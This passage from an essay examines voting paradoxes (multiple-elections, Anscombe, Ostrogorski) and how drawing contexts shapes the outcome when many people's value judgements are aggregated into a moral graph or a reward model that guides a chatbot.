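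The total support for DDD is then

*Q*(DDD) = 3*n*₀ + *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃

They call the first term, 3*n*₀, coherent support, because it comes from people who voted for the whole combination, minus those who voted for its opposite. The other three terms are incoherent support, from people who agree with DDD on two offices and disagree on one. Coherent support counts three times as much because a DDD voter helps the Democrats in three races, while a DDR voter helps them in two and hurts them in one, for a net gain of one. The word "incoherent" is not a criticism of the voters, who may have excellent reasons for a mixed ballot.

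In the three-voter example, *n*₀ is 0 and the other differences are each 1, so *Q*(DDD) is 3 and all of it is incoherent. A single person voting DDD would also produce a *Q* of 3 and a one-vote lead in every race. Someone who sees only these leads can't tell whether they came from three people who each reject part of the result or from one person who wants all of it.

The 13-voter example is more extreme. The formula for RDD, 3*n*₃ + *n*₀ − *n*₁ − *n*₂, comes to −3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 3. Direct support is negative because RDD received no votes and its opposite, DRR, received one, so RDD wins entirely on the votes of people who disagreed with part of it.

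This measure shows only a combination's lead over its opposite, so we still have to count its direct supporters separately. If 40% of voters choose DDD and another 40% choose RRR, *n*₀ is zero and DDD has no coherent support.

Brams and colleagues then derive an exact condition for DDD to win:

*n*₀ + *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ > 2 × (the largest of *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃)

If DDD has the fewest votes, *n*₀ is zero or negative, and the other three terms have to make up for it. The paradox can then occur only if all three are positive and fairly similar in size, and the largest exceeds RRR's lead over DDD.

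In a moral graph with three contexts, the paradox would therefore need three groups of roughly similar size, each on the losing side in a different context. If the same people lose in every context, everyone else has chosen the winning combination. We usually think it fairer when no group loses every time, but spreading the losses also reduces the number of people who get everything they wanted. A combination that nobody chose may be a sign of a divided public in which different people lose in different contexts, which many people would accept.

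### The reply from total agreement

The formula for *Q* also gives a good reason to count issue by issue. Suppose each voter gives a combination one point for each office on which they agree with it and subtracts one for each office on which they disagree. A DDD voter gives 3 points to DDD, 1 to each combination with two Ds, −1 to each with one D, and −3 to RRR. A combination's total from all voters equals its *Q*.

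Brams and colleagues' first theorem states that the issue-by-issue winner has the highest *Q*. A combination's *Q* is the sum of its leads in the separate races. Choosing the majority's candidate in every race makes each lead positive, and changing any choice turns a positive lead into a negative one. So no other combination can have more total agreement, even if it has more direct supporters.

Choosing comfort in every context matches six of the nine judgements made by Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana's combination matches all three of her judgements but only one of Ben's and one of Chloe's, five in total. If the aim is to match as many individual judgements as possible, comfort in every context is the right combination, even though nobody chose it.

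This reply assumes that every agreement is worth the same. Brams and colleagues note that the method treats a ballot as a ranking of all eight combinations in four levels, with equal steps between them. But Ana might think candour about a user's writing is essential, because false praise could lead someone to quit a job, and care much less about the other two contexts. She would then rank comfort everywhere far below her own choice, while the scoring puts it only one step down.

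Even with total agreement, the issue-by-issue winner can lose a direct vote against some other combination, which voting theorists call Ostrogorski's paradox. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes the related Anscombe's paradox, in which a majority would be happier with the opposite decision on every issue. Brams and colleagues warn against assuming that voters prefer another combination. They are right about their own example, but in other cases voters may prefer one.

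The theorem concerns majority winners, but the moral graph picks winners with PageRank. The two methods pick the same winner when a context has two values and one link. With more values they can differ, because PageRank passes support along chains of links. A list of PageRank winners may therefore not have the highest total agreement, so supporters of the moral graph can't use the theorem to defend it. They would have to argue that passing support along finds wiser values, and that this is worth some loss of agreement.

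### What happened in real votes

In the best-known real case, California voters faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990, covering subjects such as child care, the environment and term limits. Brams and colleagues analysed images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where 11 of the propositions got more votes for than against. None of these voters had chosen the winning side on all 28.

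Brams and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, so more than 99% of them would have received no votes even if every voter had chosen a different one. The most common ballot, cast by 1.75% of voters, was blank on all 28 propositions, and the next, cast by 1.72%, was "no" on all of them. The ballot that exactly matched the *Los Angeles Times* recommendations came fifth, with 0.29%. The opposite of the winning combination also received no votes, so the result was not a complete reversal.

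A moral graph with 28 contexts and two values in each would also allow about 268 million combinations. With a few hundred participants, almost any full list of values would have no exact supporters, including a list chosen by experts or by a vote on whole combinations, so the lack of exact support is no reason to prefer another list. It would be more useful to know how many of the 28 results a typical voter agreed with, but Brams and colleagues do not report this.

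Their analysis of three environmental bond issues on the same ballot is more informative, because there were only eight yes-or-no combinations. In the county, the first and third bonds passed and the second failed. Fewer than 6% of voters had chosen that combination, which made it the fifth most popular, while 26% voted for all three bonds and 25% voted against all three. The winning combination was an unpopular compromise between two large groups that each voted consistently.

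Brams and colleagues call the outcome a hodgepodge because it favours the environment on the first and third bonds but opposes it on the second. A voter could reasonably want that combination, since the second bond might have been badly designed or too expensive, but few seem to have wanted it. The mixed result came mainly from adding the votes of people who wanted all the bonds or none to those of smaller groups that tipped each contest.

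The result also depended on how abstentions were counted, which ranged from 7.1% to 16.3% across the 28 propositions. Brams and colleagues tried two ways of counting votes for whole combinations on the three bonds, and these gave different winners. One counted an abstention as support for both "yes" and "no", and the other divided the voter's single vote among the combinations that fitted their ballot. The same problem could affect moral graphs, which have far more blanks to interpret.

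Evidence from federal elections is weaker. Few data sets recorded how individuals voted for president, senator and representative together, so Brams and colleagues treated congressional districts as if they were voters. In 1976 the winning combination, DDD, was also the most common, with 40.8% of the districts that had a Senate race. In 1980 the winner, RRD, came fourth with 14.3%. In ten comparisons of two offices at a time, covering the presidential elections from 1976 to 1992, the winning combination always came first or second. Treating a whole district as one voter probably hides many mixed ballots, so these figures may understate how common the paradox is.

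*The Paradox of Multiple Elections and Divided Government*, a later article in the *American Review of Politics*, used surveys of individual voters from the American National Election Studies. It reports that the paradox appeared when elections produced divided government but not when one party won everything. The 2000 elections broke a pattern that had held for the 12 previous presidential elections, and the article explains the exception by redefining the paradox. Changing the definition after finding an exception weakens the evidence. The article also describes the paradox more loosely than Brams and colleagues do, as a winning combination that most voters do not prefer.

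The paradox can arise in ordinary politics, as it did in two votes in the US House of Representatives in 1993. The House passed President Clinton's budget in August and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in November. But 18% of members voted for both, while 36% supported only NAFTA, 32% supported only the budget and 14% opposed both. The winning combination, passing both, therefore came third out of four, the lowest place possible with two issues.

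The budget and NAFTA bills passed with different coalitions. On the budget, 84% of Democrats and no Republicans voted in favour. On NAFTA, 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats did. Different coalitions could also choose a moral graph's winning values. Religious participants and one group of moderates might decide one context, while secular participants and another group of moderates decide the next. A majority would support each link, but only a small group in the middle would have chosen both.

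## When the combination goes against most participants

Nobody chose the combination that won in Ana, Ben and Chloe's graph, but each of them agreed with it in two of the three contexts. A majority of participants can also be on the losing side in most contexts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this in a 1976 article, "On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will", and voting theorists call it Anscombe's paradox.

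*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no issues. The table below turns it into a moral graph by replacing the issues with contexts, and yes and no with comfort and candour.

| Participant | User is in distress | User faces a decision | User shares their writing | Agrees with the majority in |
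|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Comfort | Candour | Candour | 1 of 3 |
| Eve | Candour | Comfort | Candour | 1 of 3 |
| Fay | Candour | Candour | Comfort | 1 of 3 |
| Gil | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort | 3 of 3 |
| Hal | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | Comfort (3–2) | Comfort (3–2) | Comfort (3–2) | |

Comfort wins every context by three to two, but Dan, Eve and Fay each disagree with two of the three results. If the organisers asked all five to choose between this chatbot and one that is candid in every context, the candid one would win by three to two.

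This problem differs from the multiple-elections paradox. Comfort in every context is the most popular combination here, with two supporters, and no other has more than one. It also has the most total agreement, matching nine of the 15 judgements, while its opposite matches six. But Gil and Hal account for six of those nine matches, and the total doesn't show this unevenness.

Adding contexts can make the imbalance much worse. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) describe larger versions of the same example in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*. With ten contexts and 19 participants, nine people want comfort everywhere, and each of the other ten wants it in just one context, a different one for each person. Comfort wins every context by ten to nine, although ten of the 19 participants disagree with the result in nine contexts out of ten. Many people would accept a mixed result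 if everyone won most of the time, but in this example only nine of the 19 do.

The majorities don't all have to be this narrow. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch, 2022) gives an example with nine voters and seven topics in which four of the majorities are six to three. Five of the voters still agree with only two or three of the results.

These examples assume that every context matters equally to everyone, and that people support a combination if they agree with it in more than half the contexts. Dan might be content with the chatbot because he cares mostly about users in distress, where he got his way. Klingefjord and colleagues could add that people often accept a result they didn't vote for, as the 89% approval in their trial suggests. But that approval concerned one value per person, and someone who accepts losing once may still object to losing in most contexts.

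### A vote between two packages

In 1976 Rae and Daudt presented a related formal paradox about voting for parties. Two parties take opposite positions on every issue, and people vote for the party they agree with on more issues. The winning party can then hold the minority position on most issues. Rae and Daudt named the paradox after Moisey Ostrogorski, an early scholar of political parties. His 1902 treatise was about the failings of representation through parties, and their paradox formalizes one such failing.

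Grandi illustrates this with three voters and two parties, the Mountain Party and the Plain Party. One voter agrees with the Mountain Party only on economic policy, another agrees with it only on foreign policy, and the third agrees with it on both. All three side with the Plain Party on social policy. The Plain Party wins by two votes to one, although a majority prefers the Mountain Party's position on two of the three issues.

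Something similar could happen if two companies offered chatbots, one always comforting and one always candid. Dan, Eve and Fay would pick the candid one. A company that looked at its sales would conclude that the public wants candour, but if it polled the same people about each context, it would conclude that they want comfort.

The trouble in Grandi's example arises partly because voters can choose only between two party platforms. If they could also vote for the combination of majority positions on each issue, it would not lose to either platform. Baharav and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, in which Ostrogorski's paradox occurs when the combination of majority positions loses a direct vote against some other combination. This definition suits a moral graph better, because its organisers can combine values in any way. Anscombe's paradox is the special case in which the combination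 of majority positions loses to its exact opposite.

Baharav and colleagues prove that Ostrogorski's paradox occurs exactly when Anscombe's paradox occurs on some subset of the issues. People comparing two combinations can ignore every issue where the two match, and on the remaining issues the combinations are opposites.

High overall agreement can therefore hide the problem. Suppose Dan and the others judge 17 more contexts and all agree on every one. Each person now agrees with the majority in at least 18 of the 20 contexts, and 94% of all judgements match the majority result. But three of the five would still vote to replace comfort with candour in the original three contexts.

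### Why no other combination is a safe choice

A Condorcet winner is a combination that loses no direct vote against any other. If each context has two values and people judge the contexts separately, only a context-by-context majority can be a Condorcet winner, so critics of context-by-context counting can't point to a different combination as the Condorcet winner.

Suppose a combination contains the less popular value in some context. Replacing it with the more popular value gives a new combination that differs only in that context. Everyone who favours the more popular value there prefers the new combination, and everyone who favours the other value prefers the original. The new combination therefore beats the original in a vote, so the original was not a Condorcet winner.

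So if the majority combination loses to another, there is no Condorcet winner at all. Dan, Eve, Fay, Gil and Hal would go round in a circle:

1. Candour everywhere beats comfort everywhere, with the votes of Dan, Eve and Fay.
2. Adding comfort for users in distress beats candour everywhere, with the votes of Dan, Gil and Hal.
3. Adding comfort for users facing a decision beats that combination, with the votes of Eve, Gil and Hal.
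4. Adding comfort for users who share their writing wins with the votes of Fay, Gil and Hal, and the group is back at comfort everywhere.

Settling each context separately may produce a combination that a majority dislikes, but every alternative would also lose a majority vote to some other combination. This is a strong argument for settling contexts separately.

The point supports majority voting more than it supports PageRank. The same proof works with three or more values in a context. If most participants prefer another value to the PageRank winner there, replacing the winner with that value produces a combination that beats the original. So a value that won through a long chain of links, but would lose a direct comparison, can't be part of a Condorcet winner.

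It can also be very difficult to tell whether the majority combination is a Condorcet winner. Baharav and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. A single combination that beats the majority combination is enough to show that it isn't a Condorcet winner, but showing that it is one requires ruling out every other combination, and with 30 contexts there are about a billion.

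Their proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already knew to be hard, which is deciding whether there is a combination that all *n* voters prefer to "yes" on every issue. The problem is easy if there is an issue that all *n* voters oppose, so Baharav and colleagues set that case aside. They then add *n* − 1 voters who want "yes" on everything, which makes "yes" on every issue the majority combination. Another combination can beat it in a direct vote only if all the original *n* voters prefer that combination, so any quick method for deciding whether the majority combination can be beaten would also solve the original problem.

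Baharav and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because opponents of the majority combination may be unable to find the one that would defeat it. This is weak reassurance for a moral graph, because the result concerns the hardest cases as the number of issues grows, and a computer can check all 1,024 combinations of ten two-value contexts almost instantly. If everyone has judged every context, the organisers can easily detect Anscombe's paradox at any size by counting how often each participant agrees with the results.

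### Conditions that rule the paradoxes out

In 1983 Carl Wagner found the "rule of three-fourths", a condition that excludes Anscombe's paradox. If the majorities average at least 75% across all issues, a majority of voters can't disagree with most of the results.

To see why, suppose that more than half of the participants each agree with fewer than half of the results. The rest can agree with 100% at most. Average agreement is then below

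½ × 50% + ½ × 100% = 75%

The average is the same whether we calculate it person by person or context by context, because both calculations count the same judgements. So if the majorities average 75% or more, the paradox can't occur. In the table above they average only 60%.

The paradox doesn't always occur when the average is below 75%. Ana, Ben and Chloe's average was 67%, and all three agreed with most of the results. But organisers can't safely use a lower threshold. Suppose 101 people judge 101 contexts, 50 people agree with every result, and the other 51 agree with 50 results each. If those agreements are spread evenly, every context has a majority of about 75% and the average is 74.5%, but 51 people still disagree with most of the results.

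Excluding Ostrogorski's paradox requires a stronger condition. Baharav and colleagues show that a majority of at least 75% on every issue is enough, because any subset of the issues then also averages at least 75%. The example with 20 contexts does not meet this condition. Its majorities average 94%, but three of them are only 60%.

Other conditions depend on how people's opinions are related. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer report a result by Laffond and Lainé that Anscombe's paradox can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41.4% of the issues. A sample of 500 Americans would be unlikely to meet this condition, because a single pair of people with very different values would violate it.

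Laffond and Lainé also introduced the single-switch condition, which excludes Ostrogorski's paradox. Opinions are single-switch if we can order the contexts so that every participant changes value at most once. For example, if the contexts run from most to least emotional, some participants might want comfort up to a certain point and candour after it, and others the reverse. Before checking, we may also swap the names of the two values in some contexts, if we do so for everyone.

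Ana, Ben and Chloe meet this condition if we swap the names in the middle context. Comfort everywhere is therefore a Condorcet winner in their graph, although none of them chose it. Dan, Eve, Fay and Gil don't meet the condition. Baharav and colleagues show that every set of judgements that fails it contains a small pattern involving either three voters and four issues or four voters and three issues, and these four people's judgements form one of these patterns.

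They also give a fast way to check the condition, with running time proportional to the number of judgements. If a graph failed the check, the organisers could publish the 12 judgements responsible, and anyone could verify them. But few graphs are likely to pass. The chance that random opinions are single-switch approaches zero as the numbers of voters and issues grow, and there is no obvious way to order contexts about faith, parenting and political violence along a line.

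Fritsch objects that conditions like these are of limited practical use because it is unclear whether a given group meets them. This objection is weaker when organisers can check the votes. The rule of three-fourths is especially convenient because it requires only the totals for each context, not a record of who gave which judgement.

### When some contexts matter more than others

The results so far treat every context as equally important. Baharav and colleagues extend them to cases where some contexts carry more weight than others. Everyone might use the same weights, for example if the organisers of a moral graph weighted each context by how often it comes up in conversations. A Condorcet winner would then still have to be a context-by-context majority, and the single-switch condition and both versions of the 75% rule would still work, with agreement measured by weight.

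When each person has their own weights, Baharav and colleagues decide each issue by adding up the weight on each side instead of counting people. With figures chosen to fit their general example, suppose 13 participants judge two contexts and all want comfort in the second. In the first, six want comfort and each give that context 70% of their weight, while seven want candour and each give it about 51%. Comfort wins the first context with a total weight of 4.2 against 3.6, although most participants favour candour there. The seven who wanted candour would all vote against the overall result, because they care more about the context they lost.

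The opinions in this example are single-switch, so that condition no longer rules out Anscombe's paradox. The rule of three-fourths still does, if we measure each person's agreement by their own weights and average the results. Here the average is about 72%, which is too low for the rule to apply.

Individual weights can also model missing judgements, although Baharav and colleagues do not use them for this. A participant who judged three links in a moral graph could give each a weight of one third and every other link zero. If everyone judged three links, the side with more weight is the side with more votes.

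If participants in the 2023 trial made 1,500 judgements and at least 1,125 of those judgements matched the results, then at most half of the participants disagreed with the results on most of the stories they judged.

This guarantee is narrower than it looks, because a weight of zero means that a person doesn't care about a link, whereas most participants never saw it. Someone who agreed with two of their three results might disagree with most of the other 97. If a participant would agree with only 45% of the full list, and the software picked three links at random, there would still be a 43% chance that they agreed with at least two.

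### Testing a moral graph's votes

Sparse data matter less for estimating average agreement across the whole graph. For each pair of values put to participants, the organisers could calculate the share of votes that went to the more popular answer, then average these shares over all the pairs. If the people who judged each pair were a random sample, this average would estimate how much all 500 participants agree with the results, even though nobody judged more than three pairs.

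With 1,500 judgements, the margin of error for the average would be roughly two percentage points. The stricter test, which requires 75% in every context, would need far more data, because a link with 15 judgements has a margin of error of about 22 points. The organisers couldn't tell a link that 60% of participants support from one that 80% support.

Even if a link passed the test, that might not show that participants agree with the value PageRank ranks first, because the people who judged the link may never have seen that value. The test would have to include direct comparisons with it.

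The published links alone would make agreement look higher than it is. A link appears in the graph only if a majority backed it, so the pairs that divided people most are missing. Suppose participants judge ten pairs, of which six get 85% support and four get 55%. The average is 73%, just below the threshold. If the organisers drop the four contested pairs, the average rises to 85%, well above it. A model trained on the graph still has to act when the values in those four pairs conflict, and some participants will dislike what it does, even though the organisers could argue that nobody has lost because the graph doesn't rank the values in those pairs.

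Small samples add to the effect, because the organisers identify the majority from the same votes they use to measure it. If 15 people each answered by tossing a coin, the larger side would still average about 60% of the votes.

Matching stories to participants' own values could raise the figures further. Suppose 100 of the 500 participants have cards about faith, and 90% of them support a link about faith, but only 40% of the other 400 would. If only the first group judged the link, the votes would show 90% support, while support among all participants would be 50%. Matching could also lower some figures, since some people would see a story in which the character gives up the value they hold.

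Organisers could correct for both the matching and the small samples by giving each participant one extra story, chosen at random from all the links, and counting how often their answers agree with the link's published direction. With 500 participants, this would measure average agreement to within about four percentage points.

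## The view that drawing the contexts decides the result

Somebody has to decide what counts as one context before the organisers can count how often participants agree with the results. That decision can remove a paradox even if nobody changes their mind. With two values in each context, the multiple-elections paradox needs at least three contexts. So if the organisers merged two of Ana, Ben and Chloe's three contexts and everyone judged both of the remaining ones, the winning combination could no longer come last. Redrawing the contexts can also change which values win. On this view, whoever draws the contexts has settled much of the outcome before any participant judges a story.

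### Choices that participants don't make

Participants in the 2023 trial chose which scenario to discuss, but other people or a language model made the choices that fix a moral graph's contexts:

1. Researchers pick the scenarios.
2. A language model reads each scenario and writes the context strings.
3. Whoever instructs that model decides, deliberately or not, how fine the contexts are. "When advising a child about school" is finer than "when advising someone".
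4. When a chatbot uses the graph, a language model describes each new conversation in a fresh context string and matches it to the strings stored in the graph.

It isn't clear how many contexts the trial had. Klingefjord and colleagues formally define a context as a short string, but in discussing over-optimisation they say that the context in their experiments is "simply the prompt", and that it could more generally be a stretch of a conversation. If the prompt was the context, the trial had three contexts, with an average of 500 wisdom judgements in each. But their examples of winning values come from two contexts for each of the three questions, so there were at least six contexts, with an average of at most 250 judgements in each.

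The paper describes a careful procedure for deciding when two values cards are the same. Among other conditions, the cards must be about equally detailed, and people who wrote one card must feel that the other fully captures what they care about. In the trial, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well. The paper describes no such procedure for contexts, so "When advising someone in distress" and "when a user feels overwhelmed" could enter the graph as separate contexts with separate winners, although they describe the same conversations.

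Matching adds another choice each time the chatbot replies. A parent who feels overwhelmed because a child refuses medication is in distress and also faces a medical decision. If the graph has a different winner for each of these contexts, the description of the context that the language model happens to write determines which value guides the reply. Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrate the matching but do not say how close a match must be, or what the chatbot should do if no stored context fits.

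Even a sensible boundary can work badly if the model misjudges which side some users are on. Suppose a graph has separate contexts for adults and minors, and the model has 900 adult users and 100 minors. If it guesses correctly for 90% of each group, it will apply the winning value for minors to 90 minors and 90 adults. Half the users it treats as minors would be adults.

How much of a conversation counts as one context also matters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine-learning systems that combine many people's preferences, describes a training method for long dialogues that focuses on key segments. The method's designers considered single turns too local and whole sessions too coarse. A moral graph needs a similar compromise. If the context changes with every message, the chatbot may swing between values, and if it never changes, a user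 who starts to panic will keep getting advice suited to a calm person.

### Two readings of the transfer test

In the trial's transfer test, participants selected cards from their own scenario and from the other two at almost the same rate (38.2% and 38.3%), which is relevant to how much the boundaries between scenarios matter.

Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that values generalise, since people would otherwise have selected only cards from their own scenario. A card about helping users make an informed choice, for example, could suit questions about both abortion and homework. Values that generalise would help a chatbot answer questions nobody put to participants.

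The result could also mean that these particular boundaries carried little information, since knowing which question had prompted a card did not help to predict whether people would want to apply it. Values may still depend heavily on context, but on features that could be present under any of the three questions, such as the user being frightened or having already made a decision.

The way the software chose the cards makes it hard to decide between these readings. It took the 12 cards with the most votes per showing and the 12 newest, ranked them by how closely they resembled the participant's own card, and showed the top six. A participant who had written about a child's homework was therefore unlikely to see a card about religious teaching on abortion, which would have shown a larger difference. A random selection of cards for each participant would have been a fairer test.

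The test also recorded only which cards were acceptable, whereas the graph depends on which of two values is wiser. Someone might accept both discipline and curiosity in two situations, but judge discipline wiser in one and curiosity wiser in the other. The transfer test would record no difference between the situations, while a moral graph would need a separate context for each.

Chance could also hide a modest difference. If all 500 participants saw six cards each, there were 3,000 showings in total, and the gap between the two percentages has a margin of error of about four points. A large difference is therefore unlikely among the cards that people saw, but organisers can't use the test to decide where to draw boundaries or whether they can safely merge contexts.

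### How merging contexts changes the winner

In a hypothetical graph, participants compare guidance with autonomy as values for advising a user on a personal decision. 60% judge guidance wiser when the user is a minor, but only 30% do when the user is an adult. If the contexts are kept separate, guidance wins for minors and autonomy wins for adults. If the organisers pool the judgements into one context, the winner depends on how many judgements they have collected about each group.

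| Judgements about minors | Judgements about adults | Judgements for guidance | Winner after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 + 30 = 90 of 200 (45%) | Autonomy |
| 300 | 50 | 180 + 15 = 195 of 350 (56%) | Guidance |

People's opinions are the same in both rows. Guidance wins whenever more than two thirds of the judgements are about minors, and that share may be unrelated to what the chatbot's users need. In the trial, the share would have depended on which scenario participants picked and which stories the software matched to their cards.

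Organisers could instead weight the two groups by how often each asks for advice. This is easier to defend, but it doesn't fix the problem with merging the contexts. If only one user in ten is a minor, autonomy wins with about two thirds of the weighted vote, and minors get the value that most participants thought less wise for them.

Merging can also mean asking people one broader question instead of pooling the answers they have already given, and the two methods can give different results. Pooling the judgements of Dan, Eve, Fay, Gil and Hal favours comfort, but candour would win if each of them gave a single answer for all three contexts, naming the value they favour in most of those contexts.

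PageRank, which passes score along links from less wise values to wiser ones, creates a further problem. Suppose a graph has three contexts. In all three, participants judge A wiser than both P and Q. They also judge B wiser than R in the first context, S in the second and T in the third. The scores below use the standard formula with a damping factor of 0.85 and count only values that have a link.

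| | Values with a link to A | Values with a link to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First context | P, Q | R | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Second context | P, Q | S | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Third context | P, Q | T | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| All three merged | P, Q | R, S, T | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Value A wins comfortably in every context, but value B wins if the organisers merge the contexts. The links to A come from the same two values in every context, while each context adds a new link to B.

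Keeping all three copies of each repeated link would not help A. PageRank divides a value's score among its outgoing links, so each of the three copies from P to A would carry a third of P's score. Participants who found A wiser than P in three contexts would therefore give A no more support than if they had found it wiser in only one. Counting the links in all three contexts would instead put A ahead by six to three.

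The result also depends on how finely the organisers distinguish values. If R, S and T were slightly different versions of one value and the organisers merged them into a single card, B would receive one link in the merged context and A would win again, by 0.36 to 0.25. B therefore wins only if the organisers merge different contexts but keep similar values on separate cards.

### Why finer contexts are not always better

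Each time organisers divide a context, they have fewer judgements for each link, so the narrowest contexts are not always the best choice, although these examples might suggest they are. The trial averaged at most 15 judgements per link. If 60% of the population would support a link, a random group of 15 people still has a 21% chance of having a majority against it.

If the organisers split each context into three and collect no more data, each link will have five judgements on average, and the chance of a wrong majority will rise to 32%. Merging three of the original contexts would instead give each link 45 judgements and reduce that chance to about 9%, as long as opinion is the same in all three.

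Splitting a context can also create false evidence that values depend on context. Suppose support for a link is 60% in each of three narrow contexts, and five people judge it in each. The three majorities will fail to all agree about 65% of the time. Someone reading the graph would then probably conclude that the wiser value changes with the situation, even though the majorities differed only because different people answered.

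More participants would solve this problem, but the number needed grows quickly. When true support is 60%, each link needs about 67 judgements to bring the risk of a wrong majority down to 5%. At three judgements per person, 100 links would require about 2,200 participants. Dividing every context into three would raise that to about 6,700.

Extra participants can't correct a bad merger of contexts, though. If minors and adults need different values, asking a million people about a context that combines them will only measure the mixture more precisely. Organisers who are unsure where a boundary belongs therefore have a reason to collect judgements in narrow contexts and merge them later where the results look alike. If they start with a broad context, they can't divide the results afterwards unless they recorded the detail that separates them.

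### Equivalent questions with different results

Merging and splitting change the questions that participants answer. Results can also change when organisers ask for the same information in a different form. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, studied this problem for groups that combine members' judgements on several connected questions. They did not write about AI, but an invented example with three participants shows how the problem could arise in a moral graph.

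| Participant | Comfort for a user in distress? | Comfort for a user facing a decision? | Different values for the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kim | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The alternative to comfort is candour in both contexts, so the answers to any two questions determine the answer to the third. The organisers need to ask only two of them, but the pair they choose decides the result:

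- If they ask which value suits each situation, the majority wants comfort in both, which is Ines's combination.
- If they ask about distress and whether the values should differ, the majority wants comfort for distress and candour for decisions, which is Jon's combination.
- If they ask about decisions and whether the values should differ, the majority wants candour for distress and comfort for decisions, which is Kim's combination.

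A language model could easily write the contexts as two separate situations, or treat one situation as the general case and ask whether the other is an exception. Each version collects complete information about what all three participants think, but each selects a different participant's combination.

Cariani and colleagues argue that a good method should give the same result under every equivalent description. They call this property translation invariance, an idea they adopted from the philosophy of science. They identify all the methods that have this property when the group must reach a verdict on every question, and they consider some of these methods reasonable.

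However, as Cariani and colleagues show, this property can conflict with anonymity, the principle that a result should depend on how many people hold each view and not on who they are. In the table, whichever two questions the organisers ask, one participant answers yes to both and the other two answer yes to one each. The choice of questions changes only which participant gives which answers. A method that ignores both the names and the wording therefore cannot favour one of the three combinations the participants wanted over the other two. It would have to choose candour in both contexts, which none of them wanted. Always following Ines would also give the same result under every description, but it would not be democratic.

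Cariani and colleagues would avoid the problem by letting the group leave some questions undecided. A moral graph already allows this, because the organisers can omit a link and leave the choice to the model. In this example, they could publish no ranking of comfort and candour. But the chatbot would still have to respond to a user in distress, so its developers, or the habits it acquired in training, would determine what the participants had left open.

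### One reward model for every context

The reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback is at the opposite extreme from narrow contexts. It is a program that gives each possible answer a score. Developers train it on many people's comparisons of answers to many different prompts, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey research on what happens when the people making the comparisons disagree.

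The usual training method assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer *y* to answer *z*, for a prompt *x*, depends on the difference between their scores:

*P*(*y* preferred to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *z*)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If *y* scores one point more, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. Since the prompt is part of the formula, a reward model can take some context into account. It can learn that people want different answers for a grieving user and for a user with a minor ailment, if the text of the prompt reveals the user's situation.

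Halpern and colleagues explain that in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer to a prompt, this procedure ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen competitor. This voting rule favours broadly acceptable answers, and can rank one above an answer that a majority prefers to it.

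The choice of competitors can therefore decide the winner. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a comforting answer to a candid one, so the comforting answer wins. The developers then add a third answer, a slightly worse paraphrase of the candid one. The 60 people rank it last, and the other 40 rank it between the candid answer and the comforting one. The comforting answer still wins 60% of its comparisons. The candid answer wins 40% against the comforting answer and 100% against the paraphrase, an average of 70%, so it takes first place.

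Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. Under certain technical conditions, adding a near-duplicate then barely changes the scores. But somebody still has to choose how to measure similarity. Organisers of a moral graph face the same choice when they decide whether R, S and T are one value or three, and whether two context strings describe the same situation.

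Pooling creates another difficulty when the data leave out a relevant circumstance, which researchers call a hidden context. An and Du report a proof that standard training combines hidden contexts by the Borda count. If the prompts don't reveal a user's age, the reward model will favour autonomy or guidance depending on how many comparisons involved minors, as in the merged context above. An and Du list the erasure of context among the faults that training methods can inherit from the voting rules they resemble.

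A reward model can even reverse a unanimous judgement. In practice, it has to estimate scores for answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates all its scores from one set of adjustable numbers, and a change that improves one score alters others. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that training a simple type of reward model can lead it to rank one answer above another even though everyone preferred the second.

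Suppose a reward model can measure only how comforting an answer is. Most of its training comparisons involve grieving users, for whom everyone prefers the more comforting answer, so it learns to reward comfort. When a user asks for the correct dose of a drug, it will also give the more comforting answer a higher score, even if everyone who judged that prompt preferred the plainer one. Real reward models are far more flexible, but the example shows why a large number of comparisons in one context can distort the scores in another.

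A moral graph avoids this failure because judgements in one context don't affect the ranking in another unless someone merges the two contexts. Its contexts are also written in ordinary language, so an outsider can read them, whereas a reward model's boundaries are hidden in its adjustable numbers. This makes it easier to investigate who draws the contexts, but it doesn't give organisers a neutral way to draw them.

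### Boundaries that participants can defend

Supporters of the moral graph can reply that some boundaries are much better than others, and that participants' own reasons help to identify them. Participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline where motivation was the issue, because curiosity better serves a child's sense of achievement. That reason applies to homework and music practice, but not to a child who is about to run into the road. Organisers can therefore base the boundary between motivation and physical danger on what participants think matters, rather than inventing it.

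The same test could reject an arbitrary boundary. If nobody can give a reason why "when a user feels overwhelmed" should have a different winner from "when advising someone in distress", the organisers should merge the two contexts. Minors and adults should stay separate if participants can explain why age matters, for example because minors have less experience of the consequences. This is a strong reply to the claim that organisers can draw contexts however they like, although people may disagree about which reasons are good enough.

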